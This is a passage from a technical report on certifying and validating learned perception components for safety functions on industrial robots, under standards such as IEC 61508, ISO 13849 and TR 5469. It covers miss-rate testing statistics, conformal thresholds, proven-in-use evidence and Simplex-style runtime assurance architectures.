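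A supplier may offer manufacturers a certified AI component as a way around these difficulties. IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies, so the meaning of "SIL 2 certified" depends on what the certifying body assessed. That could be the hardware, the software that runs the model, the supplier's development process, or a complete safety function under stated conditions.

Annex A of TR 5469 gives an example of certified software for running a model. Developers usually train models with off-the-shelf frameworks that have no safety certificate. They can then convert the finished model with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks, which the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes as certified. Such a certificate helps to show that the computer carries out the model's calculations correctly, but a correctly calculated score for an oil film can still fall below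 the threshold.

A certificate for hardware has the same limitation, so "AI vision on a SIL 2 platform" would be a claim about the computer, not the vision. According to another note in IEC's draft, manufacturers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but this does not give that part a final SIL. On the example robot, the final SIL also depends on the stop circuit and the brakes.

To support a PL d claim for slowing on liquid, a certificate would have to cover the full requirement for that function, including the highest permitted miss rate, and identify the exact version of the model. If the supplier later retrains the network to reduce false alarms, the new version may miss liquid films that the old one caught, so the earlier test results are no longer evidence of the detector's miss rate.

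## How much testing a claimed miss rate needs

The last condition for claiming a performance level (PL) is validation, which for an out-of-domain monitor includes showing that the detector misses no more demands than its specification allows. Engineers can estimate the miss rate only by presenting the detector with many dangerous situations and counting the misses. Simple statistics give the number of situations needed, but finding situations that represent what the robot will meet in service is much harder.

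### Tests without a miss

Suppose that the detector misses each demand with probability p. The probability that it gets through n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true miss probability is below p, n must be large enough that a detector with miss probability p would pass at most one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

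because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The 95% describes how strict the test is. It does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, which also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

The example robot meets one demand every 100 hours, and PL d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the hardware never failed, the detector could miss 10⁻⁶ × 100 = 10⁻⁴ of its demands, or one in 10,000. Confirming that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a miss. Collecting them in service would take 3 million robot hours, or 342 years for one robot running continuously. The earlier calculation reserved part of the limit for hardware failures, so it requires an even lower miss rate.

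| Highest miss rate | What it applies to | Tests if none is missed | Tests if one is missed | Robot hours in service if none is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | the example detector's assumed 5% | 59 | 93 | 5,900 |
| 1 in 1,250 | liquid on the floor | 3,700 | 5,900 | 7.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | all demands, if the hardware never failed | 30,000 | 47,400 | 3 million |
| 1 in 25,000 | all demands, with the example's hardware | 75,000 | 118,600 | 7.5 million |

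Showing that a monitor meets the requirement for liquid takes far fewer tests than showing that it meets the requirement for all demands. Collecting the evidence in service takes just as many robot hours, however, because a robot meets liquid only once in 2,000 hours. The number of hours depends only on the permitted frequency of misses and equals 3 divided by that frequency.

Allowing one miss raises the number of tests needed by more than half. The probability of at most one miss is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% when n is about 4.74/p. The tester must decide in advance how many misses to allow. If the tester plans 30,000 tests and extends them to 47,400 only after seeing a miss, a detector exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

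A detector that barely meets the requirement will nearly always fail the test. A detector ten times better than required, which misses one demand in 100,000, still has a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 30,000 test demands. A detector would have to be about 58 times better than required to have a 95% chance of passing.

If the engineers retrain the detector after a miss, they have to start the test count again. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues tested novelty detectors after every tenth pass through the training data. They found that very small changes in the network could change novelty detection significantly while hardly affecting the network's accuracy.

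### Independent tests from realistic conditions

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. At ten images a second, the example robot would collect 30,000 images in 50 minutes while parked in front of one puddle. The images would be almost identical, so a detector that recognises one will probably recognise them all. Similarly, 100 images of each of 300 spills may amount to only 300 independent tests, which support a miss rate of 1% rather than 0.01%.

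The formula also assumes that the tester draws situations as they occur in service. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, express this with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in use. They weight a model's errors by this profile and equate the result with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. For the monitor, this means

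miss rate = sum over all kinds of demand of (share of demands × probability of a miss)

A manufacturer can estimate the profile for a named condition such as liquid on the floor. Maintenance records might show how often the liquid is water, hydraulic oil or cutting fluid, and the tester can pour them in those proportions under the factory's usual range of lighting. The estimate may be wrong, but an assessor can check it.

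There are no records of conditions that nobody has foreseen. Suppose the tests cover 99.9% of future demands and the detector never misses any of these, but it always misses the remaining 0.1%. Its miss rate is then one in 1,000, ten times the limit of one in 10,000, although it would pass any number of tests. To support that limit, the manufacturer would have to show that the tests leave out less than 0.01% of demands, which more testing of the same conditions cannot show.

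A tester cannot fill the gap by inventing strange situations either. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Can you trust your Agent?* that, strictly speaking, an unknown disturbance becomes known once somebody defines it, and that this applies to their own experiments.

Demands collected in service partly avoid this problem, because the factory determines how often each kind occurs. But they represent only the factories where the robots have worked. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. A detector with a perfect record in car plants might do badly in a bakery with flour on the floor.

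### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction, which the SAFE detector uses to set its thresholds, comes with a mathematical guarantee, so a supplier might present it as a substitute for all this testing. However, the usual guarantee concerns false alarms. In a simple version, an engineer records the highest score from each of n normal runs and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position

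k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95. If the engineer adds a new normal run to the list, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It triggers an alarm only in one of the top five, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

The method works with any detector, as long as new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. It also needs enough recorded runs, because with ten, even setting the alarm threshold at the highest score only limits false alarms to one in eleven, or 9%.

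The guarantee does not limit the miss rate. Even a detector that produced random numbers without using the camera would satisfy it, while stopping 5% of normal runs and missing 95% of dangerous ones.

An engineer could instead calibrate the threshold on recorded spills, setting τ just below the lowest score among n of them. The probability that a new spill scores lower than all of these is at most 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in 10,000 requires 9,999 spills. This is fewer than the 30,000 needed for the zero-miss test because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the sets of spills the engineer might have recorded, whereas the zero-miss test gives 95% confidence about one particular detector. The guarantee covers only spills like the recorded ones, and a threshold low enough to catch the lowest-scoring of 9,999 spills could stop the robot on many dry floors.

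### Limits of statistical testing

Functional safety standards accept statistical evidence about software in principle. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508-3 recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for software validation at safety integrity level (SIL) 4. But IEC 61508-7 also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

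Littlewood and Strigini explain why. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, they derive the probability that it will run for another t hours:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A fleet of robots that has gone 3 million hours without a miss therefore has an even chance of going another 3 million. To claim much more than the test period shows, an observer needs strong reasons to trust the product before testing starts. In one of their examples, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, so the observer must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins.

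A manufacturer might find such reasons in its development process. If n earlier products of the same process all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). With ten earlier products, that is 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product falls short. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

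Engineers can also hope that careful work has left no faults. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that following recommended practices is evidence that software may be free of faults, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. That argument can support a short handwritten program, but it helps little with a learned detector because, as Bensalem and colleagues observe, failures of machine learning models are too easy to find for a fault-free model to be likely.

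Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion about aircraft. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, they calculate that ten copies of the system would have to run for about 114,000 years before the first expected failure. But their conclusion applies to "ultrareliability", which they define as fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Only PL e meets that definition, since the PL d band of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour counts as moderate reliability.

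Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The robot's stop qualifies because demands come once in 100 hours, but a tester can stage one in minutes. At five minutes each, 30,000 demands take 2,500 hours instead of 3 million. The 3,700 patches for the liquid requirement take about 310 hours, or eight working weeks. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, but a tester who pours the oil already knows the correct answer.

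A validation test for liquid is therefore expensive but feasible, if the patches differ from one another and represent those in the factory. Simulation would cost less. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very long tests practical, and they reject the fixed limits, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, that other writers had attributed to them. They add that doubts then shift to whether the test equipment and the program that evaluates the results can be trusted. For example, if simulated oil is shinier than real oil, a million simulated spills could all give the same misleading result.

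### Proven in use

Another route to credit is to argue that a component is proven in use, meaning that its field record is good enough to replace some of the usual development evidence. A fleet can collect hours quickly. For example, 500 robots working two shifts reach 3 million hours in 18 months.

The conditions are strict, however. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) report that the software and processor must stay exactly the same and that IEC 61508 requires a long record, for example a year or more. They consider this the cheapest of five approaches to machine learning in safety functions, but note that it rules out retraining. A manufacturer would have to leave a known weakness in the detector for 18 months to preserve its record.

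Misses are also hard to count. The robot can log every stop, but if it drives over an oil film without reacting and nobody is nearby, the miss may leave no trace. A record with no misses could mean that the detector never missed a film or that nobody noticed when it did. To tell the difference, the manufacturer needs an independent check of the floor, such as wheel-slip measurements or regular inspections, and must count demands (the times the robot meets a film) as well as operating hours.

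IEC says the third edition revises Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which covers "proven in use", with new wording, explanations and examples. Clearer rules would help manufacturers decide what to record, but the records would still lack any misses that nobody observed.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method for estimating a learned component's failure probability from field data collected in "shadow mode", in which engineers record the component's output but the output does not control anything. Many existing methods estimate one failure probability for all conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp consider this rarely adequate because performance depends strongly on the situation. For example, a vision system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. Their method divides the operational domain into situations, such as combinations of rain, wind and time of day, and keeps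 a separate estimate and a measure of uncertainty for each. It then combines these according to how often each situation occurs.

Suppose the example robot's fleet records 30,000 demands without a miss, 29,700 by day and 300 at night. All the demands together support a miss rate of one in 10,000, but the night demands alone support only one in 100. If the factories later add night shifts and half of all demands come at night, the evidence supports an overall rate of only about one in 200. A single estimate would hide how little of the evidence comes from night work. Engineers still have to name the situations when they divide the data this way, so they can miss a lack of evidence for a condition that nobody listed.

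### IEC TS 62998 on sensors

IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification for safety-related sensors that protect people, comes closer than ISO 13849-1 to setting a limit on misses. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, it calculates the probability of dangerous output from the distribution of a sensor's measurements and reduces the permitted probability as the SIL rises. The criterion is

P > 1 − L/D

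where P is the probability that the output is acceptable, L is the highest permitted frequency of dangerous failure, and D is the demand rate. With L = 10⁻⁶ and D = 0.01 per hour, P must exceed 0.9999. This is the same limit of one miss in 10,000 as before.

The specification also defines performance classes, which can be much stricter than a limit calculated from the robot's own demand rate. Morikawa and Matsubara report that SIL 3 corresponds to class E, which limits the probability of a dangerous output to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The formula gives this figure for four demands an hour. At that rate, the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, the figure for class D. Testing a monitor against the class D figure would take 12 million demands without a miss, 400 times as many as testing it against the limit calculated from the robot's own demand rate.

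Morikawa and Matsubara apply the criterion to a learned component that measures distance. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm and the application tolerates errors of up to 8 cm either way, about six measurements in 100,000 will fall outside the tolerance, which meets the limit of one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate a standard deviation from a few hundred measurements, so the method seems to avoid 30,000 tests.

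The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the normal curve holds even for errors so large that they rarely appear in the data. This is reasonable for electrical noise in a simple sensor. But a neural network can be accurate to 2 cm on ordinary shelves and wrong by 3 metres on a sheet of glass, and the larger error doesn't come from the same noise as the small ones. The assumption fits a liquid detector even less well, because a film that is invisible in the image gets the same score as a dry floor every time. The specification gives manufacturers a recognised way to state a requirement for misses, but the evidence for a learned detector still has to come mostly from counting misses in tests.

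### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A miss rate also leaves out what happens after an alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take this into account. They give each moment of a run a safety score and a mission score, and add up each score over the rest of the run to obtain a total S for safety and M for the mission. Averaged over the operational domain, the measures are

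safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(with a perfect model) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard that existed without the monitor.

The team tested a monitor on a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare in the camera image. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

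| What the team counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| errors by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured by detection errors, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with few false alarms. But it prevented only half of the accidents, which happened in 15% of the runs, and it reduced driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much partly because a false alarm in a single frame ended the run, so even a low rate of false alarms per frame stopped the car most of the time.

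An alarm can even reduce safety. In another experiment, a drone that could no longer determine its position selected emergency landing sites, which the monitor could reject. If no site remained, the drone opened a parachute where it was. The safety gain was sometimes negative because the monitor rejected a good site and left the drone with a worse option.

For the example robot, let the safety score be −1 for every unanswered demand. Without the monitor, there are 0.01 of these per hour. A monitor that misses 5% of them has a safety gain of 0.0095 per hour and a residual hazard of 0.0005 per hour. If it also causes ten needless three-minute stops in a 16-hour day, its availability cost is about 3%. A performance level limits only the residual hazard, which here is 500 times the limit for PL d. The 95% safety gain does not support a claim to a performance level, but it may be a very good reason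 to fit the monitor as an extra precaution.

### Published results and the requirement

Lee, Schätzle and colleagues built a monitor for farm machines that judges whether a camera image is good enough for safe operation (*Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*, 2025). They tested it on 1,592 images, some clear and others dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or over-exposed. It classified 97.6% to 98.9% of them correctly, which means it made roughly 18 to 38 errors.

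Accuracy reflects both bad images that the monitor accepted and good ones that it rejected, so it is not a miss rate. Even if all 1,592 images had been bad and the monitor had rejected every one, the test would support a claimed miss rate no lower than about one in 530. This is not enough for the liquid requirement, let alone for one miss in 10,000.

Haider and colleagues measured whether alarms came early enough to prevent harm. They trained a simulated robot arm by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to pick up a box and move it to a target. It succeeded in 99 of 100 runs under familiar conditions. They then made the box larger, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table, or set it moving, and recorded 100 runs with each change. In 198 of these 500 runs, the arm dropped the object on the floor or from more than 10 cm above the table.

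Three detectors scored well on the usual measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), with averages of 0.89 to 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The team then set each threshold so that 99% of familiar data would pass, and replayed every run with a drop to find the last moment when stopping the arm would have prevented the drop. Stopping could have prevented 151 of the 198 drops. On average across the five changes, the detectors raised the alarm in time for only 52%, 55% and 65% of all drops, preventable or not. With the heavy box, the best detector was in time for 43% of drops and the others for 10% and 13%, probably because a heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it. The false alarm rate was 81% to 85%,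 because the detectors also flagged most of the disturbed runs that did not need stopping.

| Test | Relevant cases | Result | Lowest miss rate that a perfect result would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, farm camera | at most 1,592 images | 1.1% to 2.4% wrong, counting both kinds of error | 0.19% |
| Haider and colleagues, robot arm | 198 drops | 35% to 48% not caught in time | 1.5% |
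| Guerin and colleagues, car | about 8 accidents | half not prevented | 31% |
| requirement for the example robot | 30,000 demands | none missed | 0.01% |

These experiments were designed to compare methods, so their small size is not a flaw. But the miss rates they observed are also far above the required limit. Even the collision monitor of Lin and colleagues missed 6% of violations, which is 600 times the limit of one in 10,000.

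A stricter threshold would reduce misses, but the detector would also accept fewer familiar images. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) suggest measuring this effect by making the threshold strict enough to reject every unfamiliar test image, then checking what share of the images the detector still accepts. If it accepts almost none, the robot would hardly move.

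*Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) shows a similar trade-off for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The error is 1 minus the overlap between the predicted and correct regions. Rejecting the most unusual pixels, about a quarter of the total, reduced this error from 0.12 to 0.06. Reducing it to 0.05 meant rejecting 38%, and no threshold reduced it to 0.02. The network had trained on these images, so unfamiliar scenes would probably be harder. Henriksson also found that methods that worked on small test pictures did not always transfer to realistic driving images and often needed considerable tuning. When no threshold meets the requirement, the remaining options are to improve the network, restrict the operational domain or change the requirement.

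## Architectures that put the rated function outside the learned detector

A manufacturer whose detector misses too many demands can also leave it unchanged and assign the safety requirement to other parts. Conventional sensors, logic and brakes then carry out the safety function and achieve the performance level (PL) or safety integrity level (SIL). The learned detector stays on the robot only as an extra precaution (usage level C in TR 5469), so the conventional parts must protect people without it.

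### Three patterns in TR 5469

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes three architectures for systems that contain machine learning. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, engineers can combine them or use one alone.

| Pattern | Parts that carry the claim | What these parts must do alone |
|---|---|---|
| non-AI back-up with switching | the monitor that triggers the switch, the switch and the back-up | recognise danger in time and bring the robot to a safe state |
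| supervisor with a safe envelope | the limiter and its sensors | keep the robot within safe limits whatever the policy commands |
| redundancy with voting | the voter and the channels that take part | respond to every specified danger often enough, even when one channel is wrong |

In the first pattern, the back-up can be a second controller or, if the gripper holds its load without power, simply a power cut. The decision to switch is harder. TR 5469 allows a learned monitor to make it if the monitor is sufficiently independent of the main system. But if only a learned detector can trigger the stop, even excellent brakes will not be applied when it misses an oil film, so the claim again depends on the detector. To avoid this, the trigger must be conventional too.

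A conventional trigger usually checks the policy's output rather than its input. If the policy commands a dangerous speed in an ordinary aisle, a novelty detector should not raise an alarm because the input is familiar, but a speed check will detect the error. The check must also act early enough to leave the robot enough distance to stop.

A supervisor leaves the policy in control but restricts what it can do. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too simple, the learned controller ends up imitating the limiter, and there is little point in having it. For example, a permanent limit of 0.6 metres per second would make every trip of the example robot take about twice as long. A better limit depends on the clear distance d ahead. With reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the highest speed from which the robot can still stop in time is

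v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

On the oil film, where t = 0.3 seconds and a = 0.75 m/s², this gives a speed limit of 0.67 metres per second with half a metre clear and 1.02 with one metre clear. With at least 1.32 metres clear, the robot may drive at its full 1.2 metres per second. If the supervisor brakes as soon as the robot reaches the limit, the robot can always stop within the clear distance. TR 5469 mentions barrier functions, which extend this idea to more complicated movements, but notes that the resulting limits are typically conservative.

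Voting among learned detectors helps less. Suppose three detectors each miss 5% of demands, independently. If any one of them can stop the robot, the system misses a demand only when all three do, which happens once in 8,000 demands. If two must agree, the system misses one demand in 138. Both rates exceed the example's limit of one in 25,000, and independence is an optimistic assumption, because all three detectors would miss a film that leaves no trace in the image.

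With redundant channels, the safety claim still depends on learned parts unless one channel is conventional and can stop the robot by itself. In a two-out-of-three vote, for example, two learned channels could overrule a rated scanner that had correctly detected a person.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known back-up design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers must design the switching rule for each application.

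In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. They restrict the fast program to rearranging the list, so that it can't add, change or delete items, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct however badly the fast program performs.

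A robot's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because engineers often cannot determine the correct command. Sha therefore checks the state that the command would lead to. The system rejects any command that might take the machine outside the region in which the safe controller can stabilise it, and carries out all others. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the 747's control laws. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

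Engineers must verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple parts, and that the simple parts run on time and work correctly despite the faults considered in the design. On the example robot, this would rule out running the safe controller as an ordinary program on the policy's computer, where one overload could delay both.

As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety. For this robot, that means braking and holding the load; the controller doesn't need to be able to fetch parts. However, the policy may enter only states from which the safe controller can recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues enlarge this set of states for a mobile robot by switching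 between several safe controllers. Their design stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

Simplex is attractive for learned policies because engineers may be able to retrain the policy without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this is true. The policy's commands must reach the motors only through a gate that accepts or rejects them, and there must be a certified fallback. The gate must also be reliable for the whole set of commands it would accept, which is stricter than being reliable for each command separately.

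This last condition is a problem for learned detectors used as gates. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous grips, and the policy proposes another grip after each rejection. If ten proposals are all dangerous and the detector's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals, it is about 92%.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every gate. If two situations produce identical observations but require different decisions, the probability of wrongly accepting one and the probability of wrongly refusing the other add up to at least 1. A camera-based gate that allows full speed on 95% of dry floors will therefore allow it on at least 95% of floors with an invisible film of water.

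### Synergistic Simplex

Because the safe part of a Simplex design is simple, it often intervenes when there is no danger. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce these interventions by letting a self-driving car's safety layer use some outputs of the car's learned software.

Later work builds on Perception Simplex, in which a conventional algorithm finds obstacles in laser range data. Engineers can prove that this algorithm detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. They can then calculate the highest speed at which a car can always stop in time. If the learned software misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes the car to a standstill. But the safety layer has no lane information, so it also brakes for some obstacles in the next lane.

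The new design passes information in both directions between the learned software and the safety layer. When the software proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer returns the limits that the action would violate. The software can then propose another action, and the safety layer brakes if that one is also unsafe. Returning the limits adds no danger because every proposal has to pass the same check.

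The safety layer may use a learned function's output only if that function exchanges no information with the one the layer supervises, in this case obstacle detection. The design excludes outputs that feed into obstacle detection, because one error could then defeat both the detection and its check. It also excludes outputs computed from obstacle detection, because they would create a loop that the proof does not cover. Lane detection meets this condition, so the safety layer can brake for obstacles in the car's own lane and only release the throttle for those in the next lane.

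Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of design and obstacle position. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| learned software alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | none | 1 of 10 |
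| Synergistic Simplex | none | 7 of 10 |

Neither Simplex design completed a route with an obstacle in the car's own lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a second simulator, where the driving software could use the returned limits to plan a new path, the car completed 29 of 39 such routes.

The improvement is large, but the guarantee assumes working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles, so it does not cover people moving in a factory aisle. If lane detection is wrong, the safety layer may release the throttle when it should brake. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, and that Simplex designs also assume working brakes. But under machinery standards, brakes that carry out a safety function are part of the rated chain, so the comparison suggests that lane detection would need a rating too.

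The example robot could safely use the link from the scanner to the policy, which would let the policy steer around people before the scanner has to stop the robot. A link that let the learned detector shrink the scanner's field would make the detector part of the safety function.

### Clauses that could support a claim

Morikawa and Matsubara made an early attempt to match such designs to particular clauses of the standards. They scored five approaches from 0 to 3 on each of development work, hardware cost, difficulty and the work needed after retraining, with a lower total being better.

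| Approach | Clauses cited | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| independent safety monitor | IEC 61508-2:2010, 7.4; ISO 13849-1:2015, 6.2.5 (Category 2) | 7 |
| three or more redundant learned components | none in IEC 61508 or ISO 13849 | 11 |
| assessed training process | IEC 61508-3:2010, 7.4.2.12 and 7.4.2.13 | 7 |
| measured rate of dangerous output | IEC TS 62998-1:2019, clause 5 | 5 |
| proven in use | IEC 61508-3:2010, 7.4.2.12; ISO 13849-1:2015, Table 7 | 5 |

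Under the first approach, the learned component is treated as not safety-related, and the monitor must meet the SIL originally assigned to that component. Engineers must show that the two are sufficiently independent, including by checking for failures that could spread from one to the other. The monitor requires extra hardware, but after retraining the learned component, the manufacturer has to repeat only the integration tests.

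For redundancy, Morikawa and Matsubara rely on the car standard ISO 26262, under which combinations of three or more independent hardware faults need no safety measures. They concede that each learned component may still need the full measures against systematic failures, so redundancy does not avoid the difficulty.

Their reference to Category 2 fits only loosely, because a learned policy that is not safety-related cannot be the channel that carries out the safety function. The monitor has to be that channel, and it needs suitable tests of its own. The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 may give more direct guidance, since its scope, according to DIN's project page, includes non-AI safety functions for systems that use AI.

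### A flight-tested domain monitor

Conventional checks can also cover parts of the operational domain. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built at the German Aerospace Center for a neural network that looks for people on an air taxi's landing site. The team tested it on a drone. The domain allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera tilts up to 10 degrees, and flight within a marked area. A separate sub-monitor checked each of these conditions. Other checks measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a substitute for contrast) and share of edge pixels.

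The team made twelve flights, most of them over mannequins, recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of these by hand. Across all labelled images, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. In images from inside the domain, these figures rose to 96% and 87%. On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape blurred the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those on normal flights, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 within the domain.

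The improvement depends partly on the flight plan, which deliberately included altitudes of 10 and 80 metres and camera tilts of 45 degrees. Even inside the domain, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, so the monitor did not make the network dependable enough for a rating. Engineers can nevertheless specify the limits on altitude and speed and test them by accepted methods. The prototype only displayed its results to an operator, had no link to the autopilot and shared the network's computer, so it was not yet a safety function.

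*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated delivery vehicle that also used simple checks. One detects obstacles within the braking zone, and the other rejects blurred camera images. The team's original concept included a novelty monitor, but they did not implement it in this project. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four novelty detectors on a network that estimates the position of a motor's rotor. No detector caught every kind of disturbance, and the paper recommends combining such detectors with system-level checks.

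### The example robot redesigned

The example robot can follow the same approach. Conventional parts would protect people from collisions, and the learned detector would only make the robot slow down earlier.

| Part | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| laser scanner, wheel-speed sensors, safety controller and brakes | stop the robot when someone is within 1.4 metres, or within 0.5 metres if it is driving at 0.6 metres per second or less | PL d |
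| two light sensors | keep the arm still when the light is outside 200 to 1,000 lux | from the risk assessment |
| two sensors that detect magnetic strips around the permitted floor zone | stop the robot before it drives onto a ramp or another forbidden floor | PL d |
| learned detector | lowers the speed limit to 0.6 metres per second in unfamiliar scenes | none |

None of the rated sensors can detect an oil film, so the scanner's fields are based on the robot's stopping distances on oil, 1.32 metres from full speed and 0.42 metres from the lower speed. Because the wheels can slow down before a sliding robot does, the safety controller waits 0.8 seconds after the wheels reach 0.6 metres per second before it switches to the shorter field. This is the time the robot needs to slow to that speed on oil.

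This design passes the removal test for collisions with a standing person. If the detector fails, the robot may drive across oil at full speed, but it still stops with 8 centimetres to spare. The manufacturer must test the brakes on the most slippery liquid that could foreseeably reach the floor, but no longer has to show that the detector misses at most one patch of liquid in 1,250. The design also needs a longer scanner field, which will stop the robot more often on dry floors.

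The light and floor sensors check stated conditions, but TR 5469 notes that simple limits are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. The detector may still help find those gaps.

### Fewer demands on the scanner

Suppose, as before, that people trip the scanner 24 times an hour without the detector and 6 times an hour with it. The scanner's stop function fails dangerously λ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, and a worker tests it after every T = 16 hours of operation. A failure leads to an unanswered demand if someone enters the field before the next test. With D demands per hour arriving at random, the frequency of such failures is

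h = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

This gives 0.997λ for 24 demands an hour and 0.990λ for 6, so cutting the demands to a quarter reduces the frequency of these failures by less than 1%. Once the scanner has failed, the next person usually arrives long before anybody tests it. The average wait is 2.5 minutes at 24 demands an hour and 10 minutes at 6.

The detector helps more in other ways. If the scanner misses a fixed share of people, for example because their clothes reflect too little laser light, cutting the demands on it to a quarter cuts the misses to a quarter. A robot moving at half speed also has a quarter of the kinetic energy, so a collision would probably do less harm.

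These benefits do not justify a lower required level for the scanner. Moving from PL d to PL c would let the stop function fail up to three times as often. The risk graph does not support the change either, because people still use the aisles throughout the shift and the robot can hit them at full speed if the detector fails. If the manufacturer relied on the detector to justify PL c, the detector would no longer fit usage level C and would need the evidence that the redesign was meant to avoid.

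### Hot pans and blades

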